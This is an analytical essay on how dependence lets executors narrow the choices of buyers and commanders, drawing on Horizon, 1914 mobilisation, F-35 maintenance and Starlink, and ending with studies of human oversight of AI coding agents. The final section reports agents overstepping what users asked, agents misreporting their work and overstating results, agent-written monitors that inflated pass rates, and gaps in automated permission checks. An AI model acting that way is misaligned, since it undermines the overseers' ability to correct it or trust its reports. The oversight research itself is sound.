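Procurement rules allowed the Post Office to extend Fujitsu's contract without a new competition because it could not practically change contractor, which gave it a reason to stress how hard it was to leave. In both notices it wrote that it could not simply hand Horizon to another supplier. Yet in 2026 it signed a contract with Accenture to take over running Horizon from Fujitsu. It also hired OneView Commerce and Escher to supply parts of the new system, according to its announcement *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. At the time of these announcements, the companies had not yet agreed detailed timetables, and Fujitsu was to keep supporting Horizon until they settled its exit.

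Ownership of the code may have become less of an obstacle. In 2023 the Post Office paid £10 million for a licence to Horizon software, although it isn't publicly known whether the licence covers the core code. The IT expert Jason Coyne called the price cheap, "because who else would buy it?" This fits Williamson's point that the supplier depends on the customer too.

### Does the supplier get more money or more say?

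One objection is that lock-in only raises prices. In the reporting-system example, the supplier saves £0.5 million a year by imposing a system that costs the customer £2 million. It would gain more by letting her use the system she wants and charging £2 million more. If they can bargain freely over price, she pays more but keeps her choice of system.

That objection is good and seems to fit much of the cloud evidence. Microsoft's and Amazon's high returns don't show that either company made decisions its customers would have rejected. The objection is weaker when a contract fixes the price, or when the customer can't see what she loses from a choice. Deepwater had the second problem, because the Coast Guard couldn't readily judge the design choices of a contractor it thought it couldn't realistically replace.

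A supplier can sometimes change a customer's decision by changing a price. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that many customers could not or would not give up Microsoft software such as Windows Server. Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for its software than it charged some of its own cloud customers. Customers used certain Microsoft products disproportionately on Microsoft's cloud, and the CMA concluded that the licensing terms were at least part of the reason. Microsoft had therefore used customers' dependence on one product to influence their choice of another. In March 2026 the CMA found no material progress on this and announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software.

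Horizon had consequences much more serious than high prices. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, over shortfalls that Horizon reported. The BBC explains that the Post Office couldn't inspect the transaction software, because it didn't own the code, and relied on Fujitsu's assurances that the system worked. Those assurances clearly influenced decisions about whom to prosecute. Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024.

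But lock-in doesn't explain the prosecutions very well. They began years before the Post Office tried to leave, so the lack of access to the code probably mattered more than the cost of replacing Fujitsu. The Post Office also chose to prosecute, and may have known more than its reliance on assurances suggests. At a UK Parliament hearing in January 2026, a committee chair cited an August 2006 contract for Fujitsu to fix Horizon defects, and said both organisations had known about the problems. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining volumes of the public inquiry's report, which cover Horizon's history, were still some months from completion.

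Lock-in most clearly took away the Post Office's power to decide when to leave Fujitsu. It wanted a new supplier in 2012 and was still paying Fujitsu in 2026. Fujitsu didn't exactly gain that power, though. By 2024 it was itself reluctant to continue, and said it would extend the contract only if the Post Office had a viable plan to replace Horizon.

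## How military logistics limits what commanders can choose

A military commander may understand their options less clearly than the Post Office, which knew that it wanted to leave Fujitsu and could see what was stopping it. An army can carry out an order only if someone can move, supply and repair it, so the people who do this work influence which orders are worth giving. They have no right to choose the plan, but if they say that a plan is impossible and the commander can't check, they have effectively vetoed it.

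### How "it can't be done" works as a veto

Suppose a general prefers to attack in the north, but her transport chief prefers the south because it means less work. Moving the army north is impossible 40% of the time, and he always says so. He also falsely says it is impossible in a third of the remaining cases (20% of the total), so one in three of his refusals is false.

A northern attack that works is worth 4 points more to her than a southern one. If the army gets stuck halfway, the result is 10 points worse. On average, ignoring a refusal would change her result by:

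1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 10 = −5.3

She therefore goes south whenever he refuses, even if she knows exactly how often he misleads her. An independent check would be worth up to 1.3 points per refusal (1/3 × 4), but it takes time and requires a second person who understands transport. Nothing in the record would look wrong, because she chose every plan herself.

When logistics staff call a plan impossible, they often mean it is too expensive, too slow or too risky. The commander decides whether to accept the expense, delay or risk, so she can ask what the plan would require. If the answer is specific, such as "200 more trucks" or "three more days", she can make the choice herself, and another expert can check the figure. She can also review whether past refusals have always suited the person who made them.

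Some limits on a commander's choices are real but result from what the executor did earlier. If the transport chief stopped updating the northern route plans last year, the army can't go north tomorrow, however honest he is about it. Questioning him now won't restore that option. The general needed to insist earlier that he keep the plans for both routes up to date.

### The railway dispute of August 1914

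Germany's war plan in 1914 sent most of its army west to defeat France before Russia was ready. On 1 August, just after Kaiser Wilhelm II had ordered mobilisation, a telegram from London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the army east instead. Moltke replied that the arrangements had taken a year of work and that nobody could alter them. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), has Moltke imagining the ruin of a schedule of 11,000 trains running ten minutes apart. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer", the Kaiser said, referring to the elder Helmuth von Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870. The story comes largely from Moltke's own recollections, so he may have embellished it.

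The Kaiser passed the claim on to King George V in a telegram quoted by Weapons and Warfare, another history blog. He said he couldn't countermand mobilisation for "technical reasons", but would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality.

Hermann von Staab, a general from the army's railway department, heard about the conversation only after the war and took it as an insult. According to Tsouras (2013), he published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved four armies, a million men, to the east in ten days. (Popular accounts often call Staab the head of the department, but Wilhelm Groener held that post in 1914.)

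Staab and Moltke both had reasons to argue as they did. Staab was defending his department's reputation, and he had years to do his calculations. A million soldiers delivered to eastern stations would still have had no ammunition depots, maps or plan of attack. Moltke did not want to leave France alone. Three days earlier, in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) had urged the chancellor to act first against Russia and treated a war on two fronts as inevitable.

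The German general staff had kept a second plan, with the main deployment in the east, but stopped updating it in 1913. When the Kaiser ordered the forces to prepare "in accordance with the mobilization plans" (*The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, German History in Documents and Images, 1914), the army had only one. Moltke was probably right that the army couldn't turn around that night, but it was his own staff's decision the year before that had removed the option.

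Moltke also offered to give the Kaiser part of what he wanted by completing the deployment in the west and then moving troops east. The railways could manage that, since Moltke sent two corps to East Prussia at the end of August. By "impossible" he therefore meant that the change could not be made immediately or without confusion.

The Kaiser kept some control. He ordered a division to halt before it entered Luxembourg, despite Moltke's protests. Late that evening George V replied that there had been a misunderstanding about the British offer, and the Kaiser told Moltke to go ahead. Moltke and the Kaiser had wanted different things, and Moltke had used a claim about feasibility to get what he wanted. Because the British offer came to nothing, they never found out who would have prevailed.

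Historians are now more sceptical that the railways took the decision away from politicians. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the powers' mobilisation schedules dragged them into war. Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that political leaders understood what mobilisation would lead to and had not simply lost control to their generals. On this view, the timetable narrowed the Kaiser's choices on one evening but does not explain why Germany went to war.

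### Who can repair an F-35

The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps operate more than 800 F-35 fighters. A joint programme office manages their upkeep through contracts with Lockheed Martin for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engine. Commanders decide which missions to fly, but their mechanics often can't fix the aircraft those missions need.

GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023), based on visits to three bases and a survey of all fifteen, found that manufacturers controlled the information needed to diagnose and repair many components. Mechanics complained that they couldn't make simple repairs they had always made on other fighters. Part numbers were in a company database they couldn't open. Of the fourteen bases that answered a question about this, seven had to ask a company representative for the number about half the time or more, and another three always had to ask. A request for missing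 repair instructions could take 60 days to answer. When one unit had trouble with its ejection seats at sea, a manufacturer's representative had to come to the ship by helicopter.

The biggest repairs to the F-35 take place in depots. The government provided the buildings and workers, while the main contractor planned and managed the work. GAO compared the depots to subcontractors, and defence officials said this arrangement left the government with little influence over critical decisions. The services also had programmers who maintained the software of other aircraft, but they couldn't do the same for the F-35 because the programme had never acquired the source code for its more than 8 million lines of software.

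The Pentagon had largely chosen this arrangement. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* explains that purchasing rules once encouraged the Pentagon to leave long-term support to contractors, much as it later left whole programmes to lead systems integrators. A buyer that doesn't plan to do its own repairs has little reason to pay for the repair instructions. The F-35 programme planned to have its own repair depots ready by 2016, but it spent the money on other things. In 2014 GAO recommended that the programme work out which data it owned and which it needed, but the programme didn't release a strategy until July 2025.

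Lockheed Martin doesn't hold all the missing data either. One important subcontractor was slow to share its data, partly because it feared Lockheed Martin would get it.

### Why repair data is hard to buy late

Technical data rights are a buyer's legal rights to use and share the designs and manuals needed to maintain what it bought. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) sets out the American rules. The Pentagon gets unlimited rights to data that a company developed entirely with public money, and narrower rights if the company paid. It also gets unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, regardless of who paid. Those rights don't cover "detailed manufacturing or process data", which describe how the manufacturer makes the item.

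The exclusion causes disputes because some repairs resemble manufacturing. For example, a mechanic restoring a damaged coating may need the factory's instructions for applying it, which the Pentagon could call maintenance data and the company could call process data. GAO suggested that Congress clarify what happens when data fit both categories.

The best time to buy data rights is before choosing a supplier, while several companies still want the contract. But at that point nobody knows which repairs will matter in twenty years. A buyer that asks for everything pays for data it will never use, and some companies may refuse to bid. By the time the buyer knows which drawing it needs, only one company can sell it. In a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, nearly half of respondents said the price they were quoted for data or rights was not fair and reasonable.

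All five weapons GAO examined depended on single suppliers for some of their maintenance. Mechanics for the F/A-18, an older Navy fighter, had tried for more than ten years to buy the rights to some radio-frequency cables, and were taking cables out of grounded aircraft instead. Manufacturers repaired Littoral Combat Ships, which are small warships, in the order they received requests, and the Navy couldn't make them interrupt one repair for a more urgent one. The order of requests therefore determined which ship went back to sea first, a decision the Navy would normally make.

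Late buyers sometimes get the designs they want. The F/A-18 programme negotiated for a full set when it bought its last batch of aircraft, while it still had an order to offer. When the Army bought a new gun system for its Stryker armoured vehicle, it gave higher marks to bidders that offered more data rights, and it got a complete set of designs for fitting the gun. The Army still depends on one company for the basic vehicle, at a cost of about $534 million over five years.

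Other restrictions turn out not to exist. Air Force staff used a software tool to search old contracts and found that the government already had full rights to a troublesome F-15 part. F/A-18 officials said they rejected 80% of data deliveries because the contractor had marked them improperly. A buyer without the staff to read the contracts and check the markings would have had to take the contractor's word for what the buyer was allowed to do.

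### What kept the aircraft on the ground

An F-35 counts as "mission capable" when it can fly at least one of its assigned missions. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the fleet's mission-capable rate fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The share of time that aircraft could perform all their missions fell from 38% to 25%.

The evidence points more to parts shortages than to missing instructions as the reason F-35s were out of action. In the 2022 financial year, the aircraft were grounded about 27% of the time because they lacked a spare part, up from about 17% in 2020. Maintenance, which is mostly where missing instructions cause delays, grounded them for roughly another 15%, compared with a goal of 10%. Meeting that goal would have increased the time the fleet could fly by about 5 percentage points, whereas returning parts shortages to their 2020 level would have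 increased it by about 10.

The programme office came to a similar view when it reviewed its own performance. It had underestimated how many spares it would need, and some suppliers couldn't make enough. Mechanics did inspections one after another when they could have done them together, and corrosion was a problem. The office traced much of this to the services' habit of spending on new aircraft before repair facilities. The Air Force attributed part of the 2025 drop to new aircraft accepted before their software was ready.

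Missing data can also cause parts shortages. A depot that can't repair a broken component has to send it back to the manufacturer, and in March 2023 this happened to 73% of F-35 components. Manufacturers took longer than the military depots, which averaged 72 days, and more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. Officials estimated that the lack of depot capacity reduced the mission-capable rate by up to 10%. But they named money as the main reason the depots were late, and data disputes as one of several other reasons. No audit isolates the effect of missing data, though it probably accounts for the smaller part of the reduction.

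Most of the fall therefore came from a failure to deliver, and the government shares the blame because it ordered too few spares. Nothing suggests that Lockheed Martin wanted the aircraft grounded. The companies did, however, choose to keep manuals and source code that the services wanted.

The Pentagon is now trying to fix the parts problem. It aims to reach a mission-capable rate of 80% by 2030 under a new strategy that needs an extra $13.7 billion up to 2031. The strategy does not address access to data.

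### Targets that the contractor considers possible

The programme office pays Lockheed Martin bonuses for good performance, and the two negotiate the targets. From 2020 to 2023, the company could earn part of a bonus at readiness rates well below the services' minimum. Officials told GAO this was because the services and foreign buyers wanted different things and the office had to sign contracts on time. They also said that the contractor had a lot of leverage, and that the services' requirements were above what contractors would consider possible. The company's opinion of what was feasible therefore helped set the standard the government used to judge it.

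Lockheed Martin may have been right that it couldn't meet the requirements. Readiness also depends on things the company doesn't control, such as how quickly the services do their own repairs. The contracts allowed both sides to adjust the figures for such causes, and the adjustments GAO reviewed appeared to follow the rules. But in 19 of 39 periods, the adjustments raised the readiness rate enough to earn the company a larger bonus. It received over $55 million for readiness, compared with about $30 million under the unadjusted rates. Including bonuses for supplying parts, it received over $114 million of a possible $269 million, while readiness and supply generally stagnated or got worse.

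The 2024 contract dropped readiness and rewarded the company only for how well each base's stock of parts met demand. The target was 77%, down from 82% the year before. Actual performance in the last quarter of 2023 was 76%. Officials said this was partly to keep the company interested in negotiating the next contract. That contract, which runs to 2028, pays bonuses once parts shortages affect no more than 38% of the fleet, although the programme office wants to reach 15%.

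The Pentagon tolerates these arrangements because changing them would be more trouble than keeping them. When its inspector general recommended tying bonuses to the services' requirements, the Pentagon refused, saying it couldn't change the contract without lengthy negotiations.

The Pentagon has also been slow to use the power it does have. GAO has made 46 recommendations on F-35 upkeep since 2014. The Pentagon agreed with many but had implemented only 14 by March 2026, and all seven from the 2023 audit remained open. A law requires the Air Force and Navy to take over F-35 support by October 2027, but the Pentagon's plan allows until the end of 2028 to transfer several parts of it, including technical data. Relying on a contractor has worked better for the engine. Pratt & Whitney has met its targets since 2022, after earlier audits had criticised its performance.

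### The right to repair in Congress

Congress could settle some of the arguments about data by law. In 2025 both chambers passed "right to repair" provisions that would have helped the military buy repair data in advance, but congressional leaders removed them from the final defence bill, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The Trump administration had supported the general idea, and in April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Army to put repair rights into new contracts. The head of the Aerospace Industries Association warned that the Senate's version would "cripple innovation" (Roll Call, 2025).

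The objection is about investment as well as profits. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, argued that companies will invest less of their own money in defence technology if they can't keep control of the results. Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership partly supports this, but it also applies to the buyer, since the Navy has little reason to train mechanics for repairs they aren't allowed to do.

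The provisions returned in 2026. Stars and Stripes (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would make companies share parts and technical data, let other firms do repairs in wartime, and limit companies' ability to claim that information is restricted. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues* (2026) reports that the second-in-command of the Marine Corps wrote to Congress in July about difficulties caused by contractors' restrictions. By the end of that month, the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both endorsed a right to repair (Robertson, *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, 2026).

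Both chambers had agreed in 2025 too, but that made no difference to the final bill. *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 28 October 2026) still described the issue as contentious and said lawmakers needed to balance the military's access against companies' fear of losing revenue. Even a strong law would do little about the parts shortage. Lockheed Martin's own study found 48 F-35 parts that suppliers couldn't make fast enough.

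### Starlink in Ukraine

A company that runs a service can stop it much faster than a manufacturer can ground an aircraft. In September 2022, Ukraine's army was counterattacking in the south and depended on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for communications and drones. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson. According to this account, staff switched off at least a hundred terminals, Ukrainian drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to find their targets, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed. Ukraine later recaptured the town.

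The three people believed that Musk was worried about Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, without saying which part was wrong.

If Reuters is right, SpaceX could have provided the service but chose not to, even though the army using it wanted it. Nobody had to claim that providing it was impossible. If SpaceX is right, the outage had some other cause, and the company may just have failed to provide the service. Soldiers at the front couldn't have told a deliberate cut from a technical fault.

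People often confuse the Kherson episode with Musk's refusal, in the same period, of an urgent request to activate Starlink near Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage there during the attack, but he later corrected this, because coverage had never been on. Musk confirmed the refusal and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. There is little doubt that the company and its user wanted different things in the Crimea case. But Musk declined to extend a service there, whereas near Kherson he is said to have withdrawn one that soldiers were already relying on.

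It is less clear that Ukraine lost authority it once held. It had the right to decide where its army would attack, but SpaceX owned the satellites, and many of the terminals were donations. Authority drifted in the sense that the army built its operations around Starlink within a few months, and nobody had agreed that SpaceX should have a say in where the army could fight. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine. A contract makes it easier to object if service is cut, but terms of use can also cause conflict, as they did when the Pentagon and Anthropic later disagreed over limits on the military use of Anthropic's AI.

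### The Afghan air force in 2021

The Afghan air force depended on American-funded contractors to maintain its aircraft. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in which it promised to withdraw its contractors as well as its troops. The Afghan government was not a party to it. Early in 2021 American air advisers estimated that without the contractors, none of the force's aircraft types would remain effective in combat for more than a few months.

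The contractors left that spring and summer. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an American watchdog, reported in July that the readiness of the Black Hawk helicopters had fallen from 77% in May to 39% in June. Every type of aircraft was flying at least 25% beyond its recommended maintenance intervals. American advisers tried to coach Afghan mechanics by video call. Sami Sadat, an Afghan general, wrote in August that the contractors had also taken proprietary software with them.

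An Afghan commander could still order an air strike, but often no aircraft could fly it. The contractors left because the United States, which paid them, had decided to leave, so the commanders had lost control to the US government rather than to the contractors.

SIGAR later called the withdrawal of American troops and contractors the single most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces. It also listed other causes, including corruption and poor leadership, so the forces might have collapsed even with working helicopters.

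The dependence began well before 2021. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on their older Russian-designed Mi-17 helicopters. From 2017 the United States began replacing these with Black Hawks, which the mechanics had not learned to maintain. The Pentagon didn't expect the Afghan air force to support itself until at least 2030.

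## How closely people check the work of AI agents

The buyers and commanders in the earlier cases lost control partly because they couldn't check what executors told them and partly because they no longer had people who could do the work. Both could happen to someone who hands work to an AI agent. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers were the first to give agents long tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a large study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models. The study found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface, and that no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

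### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026 it normally asked for permission before any action that might do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

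Anthropic thinks most of the prompts are harmless but that many users approve them by reflex. The rate for plans shows that users of the same agent do sometimes refuse what it proposes, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Someone who asks for a plan has presumably decided to read it, and rejecting it may only mean asking for a better one. Plans are also fairly rare and written in ordinary language, whereas a programmer may get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day.

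Many approval prompts are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems caused by agents. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For instance, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

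*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information that the action doesn't contain. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a temporary folder and an hour later uploads the folder to a public website. Each command looks ordinary, so a reviewer would object to the upload only if they remembered the copying.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing this information because they were tired, short of time or overloaded. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust. This matters if a tool treats past approvals as permission for similar actions later.

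### The planted commands

To find out how closely people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

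The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that reviews actions before they happen, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Adding human review to the automated check would have helped little here, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

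The testers had no stake in the project, so a programmer working on her own code might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands or decided when each would appear. If the testers who had long sessions were less careful to begin with, fatigue would explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

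The rejection rate is another reason to doubt that the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. If Claude Code's users read a random 13.6% of prompts and reject 3% of all prompts, they must reject about 22% of those they read. That seems implausibly high, since most commands are routine. Real users probably read more prompts than the testers did, or pay more attention to the unusual ones.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and an agent that stops less often gets more done. By Anthropic's count, business users who adopted the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes. Its evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated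 check. But users chose which mode to work in, and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that the check is better than constant requests for approval. He added that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### What changed when the check became the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced it would do the same in most of its other apps. The check now lets most actions through without asking the user. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission.

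Users keep formal authority over each action because they can return to manual approval with a keystroke, but real authority over single actions has moved to the automated check, and perhaps to whoever sets its limits. Someone who used to read every prompt has lost a working veto unless they change the setting back. But a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with all permission prompts switched off, and a user who moves from that mode to the automated check gains some protection.

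This change is only partly a case of drift, because Anthropic announced it. But many users will have decided nothing themselves except to start a new session.

The automated check also has to determine what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

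Outside tests have also found gaps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic's repairs cut the check's miss rate from 12% to 7%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases with deliberately ambiguous user requests.

Authority over plans hasn't clearly moved to agents, because users can still ask for a plan and reject it. This authority may matter more than approving commands, much as the major in Simon's example influences the battle more than the gunner does. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

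But no plan covers everything. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that agents stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to. An agent that works for hours without stopping also has to settle more of the questions the plan left open, and the user may see those choices only in the finished work.

### Experienced users approve automatically but interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use is more encouraging about how people behave as they get used to agents. New users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the principal checks less as the executor becomes better informed. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

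Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A user who stops an agent and redirects it has kept real authority over that piece of work, so the figures are evidence against the idea that people simply stop paying attention.

About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show that people interrupted at the right moments, since people can only interrupt over problems they notice. People who went on to run 750 sessions may also have worked differently from casual users even in their first sessions.

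Human oversight was less common in harder work. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The agent partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user then makes the decision, but from a list that the agent drew up.

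### When nothing looks wrong

Researchers with no product to sell have found similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted mistake that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants were warned beforehand that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

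Participants found and fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost 11 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the mistake and about 6 minutes on the others.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task came straight after one where the tests had failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, a reliable agent may be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because users get fewer reminders that it can be wrong.

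Advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners caught 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that being used to delegating doesn't replace knowing how to do the work.

Outside programming, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which developed the agent. In one task, twelve people used it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. They and the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts.

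The researchers then designed a clearer display, which listed each task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. A new group of twelve people judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). All of them worked for a large technology firm and knew something about agents, so other people might do worse.

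It is even harder to notice when somebody has tampered with an agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people in simulated tasks that included hiring and healthcare, and only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was misleading them.

Organisations rely heavily on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields. It found that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Mistakes are probably easier to find in ten steps than in several hours of work.

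### Software that agents wrote and reviewed

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a principal with no formal training in software who used coding agents to build a system she could not have built herself. The system handled scheduling, payroll and notes for a healthcare practice. One agent wrote the code and others reviewed it. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

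She kept control at a few important points. She approved the approach before the agent wrote anything, tested each change on a private copy of the system, and decided whether to release it. Agents could suggest lessons for future sessions, but she decided which ones to keep. The agents had no access to the practice's real data.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable, and had to rely on monitors that the agents had written. Several of these confirmed only that steps in the backup process had happened. One audit stopped running, and no one got a warning. Another report left missing checks out of its total, which inflated its pass rate. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

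"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had started to recreate known failures to see whether the tests would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla compared her accumulated checks with established security guidance and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 relevant items.

The case shows that someone can keep the final say over software she can't read, but not that the software was safe or had fewer faults than a professional would have left. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of faults. Her approval of the hidden parts of the system depended on the quality of the reports she received.

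### Reports that overstate the results

An agent's account of its own work may be wrong even when the work is simple. One participant in the Microsoft study used the web agent to order a pizza with side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but there were only two in the basket.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test by the research group Epoch AI. AI models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. They ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

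Epoch AI could spot the exaggeration because it already knew how well the human method worked. A manager who asks agents for new research has no known result to compare theirs with, and repeating the experiments could take as much work as the original research. This is one test with one target method, so it doesn't show how often agents exaggerate. But a manager who read only the write-ups would approve projects based on results the agents hadn't achieved.

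Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from its automated check because a persuasive one might get a dangerous action approved. The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and it performed worse when Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier actions. People who supervise agents usually see the explanations.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

If people judge an agent's work better when they know how to do it themselves, it matters whether they keep that knowledge. There is still little evidence on whether programmers do. In a July 2026 experiment cited by Ferris and Bonilla, Balepur and colleagues found that coding agents helped people finish an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. They were less familiar with that particular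 code, but they had not necessarily lost programming skill.

The best-known study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025 and which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. Other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients, so the study can't prove that AI caused the fall.

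A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as differences between patients. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

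Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have got used to having a machine point out adenomas rather than forgotten how to find them. AI might even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later examinations, though the study covered only six doctors.

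The colonoscopy evidence may also understate the danger for people who use agents, because the doctors still did the whole examination by hand, while someone who delegates to an agent may stop doing the work altogether.

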